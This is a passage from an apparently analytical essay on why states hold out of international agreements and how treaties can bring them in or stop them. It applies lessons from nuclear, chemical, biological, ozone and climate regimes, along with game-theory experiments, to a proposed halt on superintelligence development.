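The number of governments that would have accepted a binding treaty is much harder to establish. The United States and Israel opposed binding commitments too. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, which relays a report in The Guardian, also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. It lists European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. A government can belong to both groups if it wants a new text that isn't binding.

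When a consensus rule gives every state a veto, only the least patient state needs to use it, and the others can look cooperative without giving anything up. If Russia had given way on 20 November, another government might have had to object in its place, or might have decided that objecting wasn't worth the embarrassment, and the outcome doesn't show which would have happened.

The convention has produced no new weapons law for 30 years, according to Antena 3, and governments that wanted one have negotiated outside it. In 2008 they agreed a ban on cluster munitions, which needed only 30 ratifications and entered into force two years later. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out. Negotiating outside the convention avoids the veto, but the resulting treaty does not bind the states that would have used it. In 2021 diplomats in Geneva warned that a ban on autonomous weapons would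 be of little use if none of the countries that joined it were making such weapons.

### Forty-four names on a list

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that governments can get around a veto and then create a new one. Negotiators in the Conference on Disarmament failed to reach consensus in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026).

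The treaty cannot enter into force, however, until 44 named states have ratified it. These are the countries that had nuclear technology during the negotiations. Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the total to 179, but nine of the 44 are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023.

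It is hard to get every state on a list this long to ratify even a popular treaty. If each of the 44 were 95 per cent likely to ratify, and each decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. Even at 98 per cent each, it would be only about 41 per cent.

The negotiators included the list so that no nuclear-capable state would be bound by a permanent ban while its rivals stayed free to test. But the list also lets each hold-out cite another as its reason for staying out. Russia revoked its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

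The ban has worked rather well even though it does not yet have full legal force. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed the treaty, have carried out all the tests since it opened for signature.

The ban still has some effect, but the hold-outs have made it fragile. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing to keep level with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny it. On-site inspections under the treaty could help settle such an accusation, but they cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

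### The offer Moscow refused

Hold-outs kept the test ban, an existing agreement, from taking legal force. The Soviet Union's refusal in 1946 kept an institution much closer to the one Bostrom has in mind from being created at all.

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

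Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months. Each state would punish violations on its own territory. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

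Whether Moscow could have accepted the offer is still disputed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits, admit foreign inspectors and halt its bomb project, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage and would always have known how to make them. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the State Department report that Baruch's plan built on, objected to the clause on punishment. The clause would have achieved less than it seemed to, because whatever the voting rule, the other powers would have had to threaten war to stop a great power caught building bombs.

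Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the first Soviet reactor started up within days of the vote. Gromyko was also asking the Americans to destroy their only atomic weapons with no reliable way of checking that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own. This suggests that Stalin would have refused a better offer too, but a government that expected the talks to fail would have behaved the same way, so it isn't proof.

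*The International Dimension* (2022), a chapter on the great dangers facing humanity, describes the American proposal as a bold step that fell far short, and blames every nation's habit of fending for itself. Both sides did this, as each wanted the other to disarm or open up first. The Soviet Union held out against Baruch's plan, but the United States was equally unwilling to accept Gromyko's.

### Four years without a bargain on viruses

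Indonesia's refusal to share samples of H5N1 bird flu had a better outcome. For decades, countries had sent flu samples free to laboratories in a WHO network, which passed suitable viruses to vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without Indonesia's permission.

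The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country has sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory, as it does over its plants and animals. She wanted a guarantee that countries supplying viruses would get affordable vaccines in return. Her critics replied that without fresh samples scientists could not tell whether the virus was adapting to spread between people, or whether vaccines in development still matched it. Both sides were right. Indonesia had a real grievance, but withholding samples to press it made everyone less safe, including Indonesians.

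The WHO's members settled the dispute in May 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries promise to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that receive them sign contracts that may, for example, commit them to setting aside at least a tenth of their pandemic vaccine for the WHO to distribute. Companies that use the network pay half its running costs. The framework covers only influenza, which left other pathogens for the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

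No H5N1 pandemic broke out in those four years, so the refusal did no measurable harm, though it could have done a great deal. It also led to a fairer arrangement, which poorer countries had been unable to get by asking. Governments may conclude that refusal is a good way to open negotiations, but the next pathogen may start a pandemic before such negotiations end.

### Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

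A country that wants nuclear weapons has little reason to bargain over the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it can stay out. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, and every other state that joins must agree not to acquire them.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to Akram, that test forced Pakistan to develop its own bomb, and India's 1998 tests forced it to test. A government defending its own programme has reason to argue this, but the order of events is consistent with it. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

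North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It announced in 1993 that it would leave, but suspended its withdrawal just before it took effect, then left in January 2003. The treaty allows any member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

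Members have also weakened the treaty by accommodating a hold-out. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, normally requires customers without recognised weapons status to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 it made an exception for India. Members that had given up the bomb partly to gain access to civilian nuclear trade could now see India keep its weapons and gain the trade as well. Akram argued that the exporters had broken their own commitments. India's ambassador called the charge baseless. Nuclear sales to India became one of Pakistan's main reasons for blocking the fissile material treaty.

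### How outsiders pull members away

A state outside an agreement can weaken it without breaking the members' rules or even building anything dangerous, because its freedom to act changes what the members want to do. In a post that defends MIRI's proposed treaty but concedes a good deal to its critics, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how this might happen to a halt on superintelligence.

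The cost of monitoring is one source of pressure. Members have to watch every country outside the agreement, including harmless ones. When there are few members, each has more outsiders to watch and fewer partners to share the cost. Small countries without large intelligence services might well prefer to wait before joining, which would keep the membership small.

Companies add to the pressure on governments to hold out. A firm whose country joins an agreement has to pay for compliance, while competitors in hold-out states do not, so it may lobby its government to stay out or leave. Firms that could make large profits by pushing ahead have a strong incentive to lobby, because they would not have to pay for the damage if their system killed everybody.

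Relatively few researchers can advance the most powerful AI systems, so if even a handful moved to a country outside the agreement, that country would gain a lot of expertise and the members would lose it. A member could also secretly violate the agreement by sending researchers to such a country to continue forbidden work without inspectors. Once members suspect each other of this, the existence of any unmonitored country gives them a reason to distrust one another.

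The last pressure is fear that an outsider may reach superintelligence first. A member that fears this, and doubts that anyone can stop the outsider, may start racing again. A small change in the outsider's prospects can then have a very large effect.

Suppose five members of an agreement have halted work on a technology and one outsider has not. Each member will resume work if the chance that a rival develops it first reaches a certain limit. The limits are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, and each country working on the technology adds 10 percentage points to the chance. The outsider alone brings it to 10 per cent, so the member with the lowest limit resumes. That raises the chance to 20 per cent, so the next member resumes, and so on until all five have. If the lowest limit had been 11 per cent, no member would have resumed.

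A government that doesn't race can still hedge by keeping its scientists together, storing equipment and preparing to restart quickly. Hedging is often legal and may be prudent, but to other members it looks much like preparing to break the agreement, so they will hedge too.

The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this account. Russia decided to match the American position on the test ban, and Trump decided to match tests that Russia and China deny carrying out. These decisions look like the start of such a sequence. Pakistan fits as well, since it followed India in seeking the bomb, though neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But most of the treaty's non-nuclear members did not follow the four states outside it, even when a neighbour had the bomb.

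One reason may be that a country whose rival gets nuclear weapons first can still shelter under an ally's deterrent or build its own later. It would have neither option if the first country to build superintelligence gained permanent control over the others, or lost control of it and everyone died. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have stronger reasons to panic than members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have had. But a member that truly believed superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. Members would abandon the agreement out of fear that a rival might build superintelligence first and succeed in controlling it.

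### Did the hold-outs derail anything?

Ord says reluctant states might "derail" the whole effort. That describes the Baruch Plan well and the fissile material treaty fairly well, since in each case the refusal left no agreement in place. It doesn't describe the test ban, which most of the world observes, or the sharing of flu viruses, which resumed on better terms.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the hardest case to judge. It has survived despite having hold-outs since it entered into force in 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it now has 191 parties. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared, though the treaty is not the only reason.

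The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent four states from acquiring the bomb outside its rules, and it has not brought about the disarmament that its nuclear members are supposed to pursue. The nine nuclear powers had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia, both parties to the treaty, held all but about 1,200 of them, so the four states outside it held less than a tenth of the total.

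Four states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made nuclear war more likely, but they have not ruined the attempt to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty's record is encouraging for dangers that grow with the number of states that pose them, but alarming for dangers that a single state could cause, such as a technology that could kill everyone the first time anyone built it.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have recently obstructed its meetings more than outsiders have. They review the treaty at conferences roughly every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that they last succeeded in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references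 to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

The 2026 conference, held from 27 April to 22 May, also failed. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February had begun a war with Iran, a party to the treaty that had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites the United States bombed in June 2025. The final draft included a sentence that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on naming Iran, according to its *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

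The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document to the members because he could see that there was no consensus. He said that no single state had blocked it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as the previous two had. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a worse situation than in 2022, when Russia stood alone. This time several countries were ready to obstruct agreement, and the five recognised nuclear powers were divided.

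Viet's account supports Chatham House more than Goodman, since he mentioned difficulties with more than one section. Before the conference abandoned the text, negotiators had also removed much of its value in search of consensus. Geo News reports that they had cut all expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, along with a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

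Viet called a third failure "disastrous". The failure did not change the treaty's legal obligations, which do not depend on a final document, and inspectors have the same rights as before. But the failures have reduced confidence that the nuclear powers will keep their side of the bargain. The non-nuclear states that have kept theirs have the most reason to resent this, and any of them can leave on three months' notice.

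## What makes a reluctant state join

North Korea is the only country to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and heavy sanctions have not brought it back. Some theorists think an agreement on superintelligence would need much less pressure to hold together, because no government that understood the danger would want to build the technology. If so, better information would do more to persuade a hold-out state than threats or payments.

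### When restraint is the best reply

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an AI race are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If both assumptions hold, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. So large an advantage also implies that AI would be improving very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, making a coup more likely.

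Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoners' dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, but would rather race than be the only one not racing. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| Payoff to a state that | if its rival holds back | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| holds back | 10 | 0 |
| races | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better whenever q is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think the agreement could work with far from perfect verification and would need little enforcement.

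The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If a government were confident of controlling its own superintelligence and valued racing alone at 9, it would hold back only if q, the chance that others hold back, were above 50 per cent. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, the game would become a prisoners' dilemma.

Trust is also harder to establish among many states. If one state racing is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, q becomes the chance that every other state holds back. With twenty other states, each independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, q is only 12 per cent.

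In Katzke and Futerman's own example, fear of the technology isn't enough to stop a government from building it. The US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. A government that fears the technology less needs more assurance about its rivals. If the US put its own chance of losing control at 1 per cent, it would hold back only if it were more than 99 per cent sure that China would not build a superintelligence.

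### Two experiments with real money

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether a shared danger makes people cooperate. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached €120, an average of €20 each, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

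| Chance of losing everything after a shortfall | Average left if nobody pays | Average left if the group just reaches €120 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At 90 per cent, every player stood to gain if the group succeeded, yet half the groups narrowly failed. At 10 per cent, players were better off keeping their money. This suggests how a government might behave if it thought the danger small. It doesn't mean that a government should accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction, since survival is worth far more than twice the cost of prevention.

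Those players could see what each other paid but could not talk. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players negotiate and varied what the players knew about the danger. The 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost a large sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

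In the simplest version, the group needed to buy 150 chips, and missing the target cost each player €15. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Nobody had any reason to back out of a plan to buy 15 each, because that would have saved €6 and lost €15. In other versions, the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the target was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. A spinning wheel settled the uncertain figures after everyone had paid.

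| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought per group | Players who bought fewer than they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| Number of chips needed | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Cooperation didn't change significantly when players were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but it was ruined when they were unsure of the threshold for avoiding it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Each chip also paid every player €0.05. A buyer therefore got back only €0.20 from a chip that cost €1 and had no reason to buy it, even though the group of ten got back €2 in total. Each player would have ended up with €30 if the group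 had bought all 200 chips, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

AI looks more like the version with the unknown threshold. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so any developer can argue that one more step will probably be safe. Convincing governments that superintelligence would be terrible may therefore achieve less than finding out roughly where the danger begins. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of such experiments, suggests that people contribute more when there is even a very uncertain threshold than when there is none.

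The games are a poor model of governments that bargain for decades, since the players were students who played once for a few euros. The games were also easier than real negotiations in one respect, because every player had the same stake and accepted that the danger was real. Even so, in both of the groups that failed with a known threshold, one player bought far fewer chips than pledged. Communication may not change how such players behave. In a later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, it helped cooperative players persevere but had no effect on committed free riders.

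### Why a voluntary coalition stays small

When a shared danger alone does not make each state want to join a treaty, the treaty has to give them a reason. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asks how many countries can sustain such a treaty when nobody can compel them. The treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it and each outsider prefers not to join.

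Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Acting costs a country 3.5, and each country that acts gives a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. If z countries act, the payoffs are:

- z − 3.5 for a country that acts
- z for a country that does not

A country acting alone would lose 2.5, so no country acts alone. If all 100 countries acted, each would gain 96.5. But the stable coalition has only four members, who gain 0.5 each, while the 96 outsiders gain 4 each.

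If one of the four leaves, the other three would each get −0.5 by carrying on, so they stop. The country that left then gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it had as a member, so each member prefers to stay. A fifth country would get 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 as an outsider, so it stays out.

A larger coalition can't keep its members this way. If one of fifty leaves, the other 49 will keep acting because they still gain 45.5 each by doing so, and the country that left gets 49 instead of 46.5. The members could threaten to stop acting for ever if anyone left, but Barrett rules out such threats because, when the time came, the members would all prefer to make a new agreement. In his general formula, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit each member gets when one more country acts. Here that is 3.5 divided by 1, so the coalition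 has four members.

The formula implies that a treaty attracts fewer members when it could bring larger benefits. If acting cost 99.5 instead of 3.5, all 100 countries would join, because the agreement would collapse if even one stayed out, but each would gain only 0.5. In the original example, only four countries join, and the world gains 386 in total, about 4 per cent of the 9,650 available.

Barrett also finds that getting members to comply is less of a problem than persuading countries to join. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty, so a penalty that deters countries from leaving will also deter them from cheating. This holds only if other countries can detect the cheating, and they could not detect the Soviet biological weapons programme.

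The model assumes that countries are identical and that the benefits of their actions add up, as they do with emissions cuts. Real countries differ, and a large one may have enough at stake to act alone. The small-coalition result applies to voluntary treaties without penalties or payments, and negotiators can add either.

### Changing the payoffs

In the example, an outsider that joins the coalition loses 3.5 and gains 1 from its own action, a net loss of 2.5. Any penalty above 2.5 for staying out makes joining worthwhile. But if each member imposes its own small penalty, as in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, the total penalty grows with the coalition. If each penalty is 0.05, an outsider prefers to join only once more than 50 others have joined. Members gradually leave a coalition smaller than that, and the remaining states quickly join a larger one.

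A treaty can deal with the tipping point by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified it. A government that signs early then loses nothing if too few others follow. The rule should specify how many countries must ratify but not which ones, because any country it names can block the treaty by not ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives 44 countries this power.

If outsiders retaliate against members with penalties of the same size, the tipping point rises from 51 other members to 75, because a country that joins escapes the members' penalties but incurs the outsiders'.

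Payments can bring in hold-outs, but only if some countries are willing to pay them. If the four members persuade a fifth country to act, they gain 4 between them, so they could pay it the 2.5 it would lose and still come out ahead. They could even pay all 96 outsiders, which would cost each member 60 and leave it with 36.5 instead of 0.5. The outsiders would have about 99 each, however, so every country would prefer to be among those receiving payments.

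*Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* suggests starting with rewards and introducing penalties later. In its model, rewards work best while few players cooperate, and penalties become useful once many do. It adds that penalties are very hard to implement in international agreements. However, the review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues found that penalties were the only design feature that showed promise outside trade and finance.

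### How the ozone treaty brought everyone in

The Montreal Protocol used both payments and penalties. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, were destroying the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries agreed in 1987 to reduce CFCs, and every member of the United Nations later ratified the protocol. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

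The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when at least eleven countries had ratified it, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Parties then had to stop importing those chemicals from non-parties and, a few years later, stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers with each new ratification. Manufacturers also had less reason to move to a hold-out state, because they could not sell to the main markets from there. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites statistical work that found the trade ban made countries more likely to join after others had joined.

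For poorer countries, the threat of losing trade was not enough. CFCs were cheap, and countries like India and China expected to need many more refrigerators. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but India and China still stayed out. In 1990 the parties created a fund for rich countries to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Like Indonesia in the dispute over flu samples, they held out until they got better terms.

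The parties to the Montreal Protocol also avoided renegotiating every time the science changed. They can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the new limits bind every party without new ratification. The 1987 text required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but within five years the parties had agreed to end it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

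Universal membership did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Another team traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities closed illicit factories, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. The treaty survived years of secret violations inside a member state because a few extra years of CFC-11 emissions slow the ozone layer's recovery but do not undo it.

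The Montreal Protocol had several advantages that a treaty on superintelligence would lack. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists an easily understood danger (skin cancer), strong scientific agreement, and reasonable substitutes for CFCs. The benefits also exceeded the costs for most countries, and for some influential ones by enough to justify acting alone. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had adopted one. That meant the rich countries should pay, since they were going to act anyway and needed the others to join so that production did not move abroad.

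The Montreal Protocol shows that trade bans and a fund can turn widespread agreement into universal membership, but the countries that founded it already wanted to act. No comparable group of countries wants to halt advanced AI regardless of what others do. Safer substitutes exist for many uses, such as drug discovery, but a government that wants military superiority will not accept a medical model instead.

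### Clubs and tariffs

Climate treaties have so far not used trade penalties against non-members. The economist William Nordhaus proposed adding them in his 2015 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from every non-member. The tariff need not match the carbon content of the goods, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

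In Nordhaus's model, no coalition that does much to cut emissions is stable without penalties, but even a small tariff can hold a large coalition together. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, his results show that whether all, some or none of the countries join depends on how the tariff compares with the carbon price.

Whether a country joins a climate club depends on both the tariff the club charges non-members and the cost of adopting its carbon price. Suppose a country's exports to the club are worth 10 per cent of its national income, and its exporters have to absorb the whole tariff. A 2 per cent tariff costs it 0.2 per cent of income, and a 5 per cent tariff costs 0.5 per cent. If the carbon price would cost it 0.4 per cent, it joins at the higher tariff but not at the lower one. If members adopted a stricter carbon price that cost it 1.2 per cent, the tariff would have to be above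 12 per cent. A country that sold the club half as much would need to face a tariff twice as high to have the same incentive.

Barrett and Dannenberg also criticise Nordhaus's assumption that all countries have agreed beforehand not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. They don't believe any country would keep that promise. If outsiders do retaliate, the game becomes either a prisoners' dilemma, in which the tariffs achieve nothing, or a game with a tipping point that the club may fail to reach. The members then have a trade war and no more climate protection than before.

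A laboratory experiment tested two ways of linking trade to a public good. In one, a single player could impose the link on everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point. Players attempted the link more often under the first rule, but they succeeded more often and ended up better off under the second. This supports the minimum-membership rule in the Montreal Protocol and counts against a government imposing penalties alone in the hope that others will follow.

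*The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, published in The Regulatory Review, describes an "existential risk sanction clause" proposed by Manfred Kohler, founder of the Regulatory Institute. Whenever states revised a treaty on any subject, they would add a clause letting them suspend their obligations to any signatory that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. One major power could start by insisting on the clause in all its agreements, and states that refused to cooperate would lose more as the clause spread. If some signatories rejected the clause, the others would replace the old treaty with a new one among themselves.

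Kohler's clause would give states a wide range of penalties without a new world body. He also proposes a separate treaty under which a qualified majority of experts or governments would decide which risks were urgent. But a powerful state could use the clause against a government that honestly disagreed about the danger, and scrapping a working treaty on health or aviation to punish a hold-out could harm everyone else more than it harmed the hold-out.

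### Threats that never have to be carried out

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the cases in which governments imposed them, because most of their effect comes from the threat. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons much more credible. Miller studied countries between 1950 and 2000 and found that, after these laws, the threat of sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes, but rarely stopped programmes already under way.

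Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons. Eight rely on American trade and protection, and give up the idea when the United States threatens sanctions. The other two go ahead and continue even after the United States imposes them. An observer who looked only at imposed sanctions would count two failures and no successes, although the policy had stopped eight of the ten programmes.

Miller's evidence is weaker on exactly what deterred the eight. Countries that depend on the United States are often protected by its nuclear weapons, so they have less need for a bomb as well as more to lose from sanctions. Losing American protection could also push a country towards a bomb. Still, his argument explains why sanctions have worked so badly against North Korea, which had little trade with the United States to lose.

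For AI, this suggests that the timing of a threat and the target's dependence on those making it matter more than the threat's severity. A credible threat might well discourage a country that has not yet begun a programme to build superintelligence and relies on trade with the states making the threat. It is much less likely to stop the American and Chinese companies already at the frontier.

### Whom could the chip supply move?

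AI chips look like an unusually strong form of leverage, because the most advanced ones depend on a handful of companies in a few friendly countries. A government may refuse to join and accept the cost of a tariff, but it cannot train a large model without chips, however much it is willing to spend.

Access to chips can also persuade a state to join. A country that wants AI for its hospitals and schools may value a reliable supply more than the chance to build its own frontier model. Suppose it values that chance at 3 and imported computing power at 5. It joins if staying out means losing the imports. If it could replace three-fifths of them through domestic production or smuggling, it would lose only 2 by staying out, less than the 3 it would give up by joining, so it would refuse.

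Most countries are in the first position. They have no advanced chip factories and, unlike the poorer countries that needed help to give up CFCs, mostly have no frontier industry to give up. Chip supply is therefore likely to work best on states that were never close to building superintelligence. Influencing these states is still useful because more of them will be able to build it as training gets cheaper, and Miller's findings suggest that threats work best before a programme begins.

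A member given chips as a reward could later use them to break the agreement, so Scher and colleagues would offer access mainly through data centres under inspection. Some poorer governments might see this as dependence on foreign powers and find it less attractive than the Montreal fund, which paid for equipment they could keep.

China is a much harder target. It has its own chip industry, though a far less advanced one, and its government is willing to spend heavily on catching up. It also refines most of the world's rare earths, which other countries' manufacturers need, so it can retaliate. Each round of restrictions gives it another reason to replace foreign suppliers.

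Washington's use of its control over chips today may also affect what that control can achieve later. A penalty persuades a country to join only if joining would end the penalty. American export controls, including the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, are meant to keep China behind, and Washington has not offered to lift them in return for a halt to superintelligence development. The controls give Beijing no reason to join if it expects them to continue anyway.

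Chip supply gives other countries almost no leverage over the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply it, but ASML's chipmaking machines contain American technology and both countries rely on American protection. No coalition has a market so large that losing it would obviously matter more to Washington than leading in AI. Other governments can offer the United States the shared safety of a mutual halt, as Katzke and Futerman propose, but that will persuade only an administration that believes the danger is real and trusts China enough to stop.

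## Can a determined outsider be detected and stopped?

Governments need less trust if they can see what their rivals are doing. But some states will turn down every reward and accept every penalty rather than join, and some members will cheat. Somebody then has to find the forbidden work and stop it. With biological, nuclear and chemical weapons, governments have usually found it easier to suspect a violation than to locate or stop it.

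### Three inspection systems and what they missed

| Treaty | What inspectors may see | What a member hid | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, because there are no inspectors | The Soviet weapons programme | A scientist defected in 1989 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, before 1991 | Mainly nuclear material that the state had declared | Iraq's efforts to enrich uranium | Iraq lost a war and had to open every site |
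| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared sites, and any other site if a member demands it | Part of Syria's arsenal | Rebels overthrew the government in 2024 |

The Soviet programme grew for years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to visit the plant, and the Soviet Union could veto any complaint to the UN Security Council. Western governments learned how big the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

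Inspectors might have missed much of it too. A vaccine factory can use the same fermenters as a weapons factory, and staff can clean them before a visit. In 2001, after six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that inspectors would learn companies' secrets without catching cheats.

Nuclear weapons are easier to police because each one needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and they found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

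The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make nuclear equipment. They must also let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium. About 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

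Detecting a violation doesn't always stop it. In 1992 samples from North Korea showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted. The following year it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

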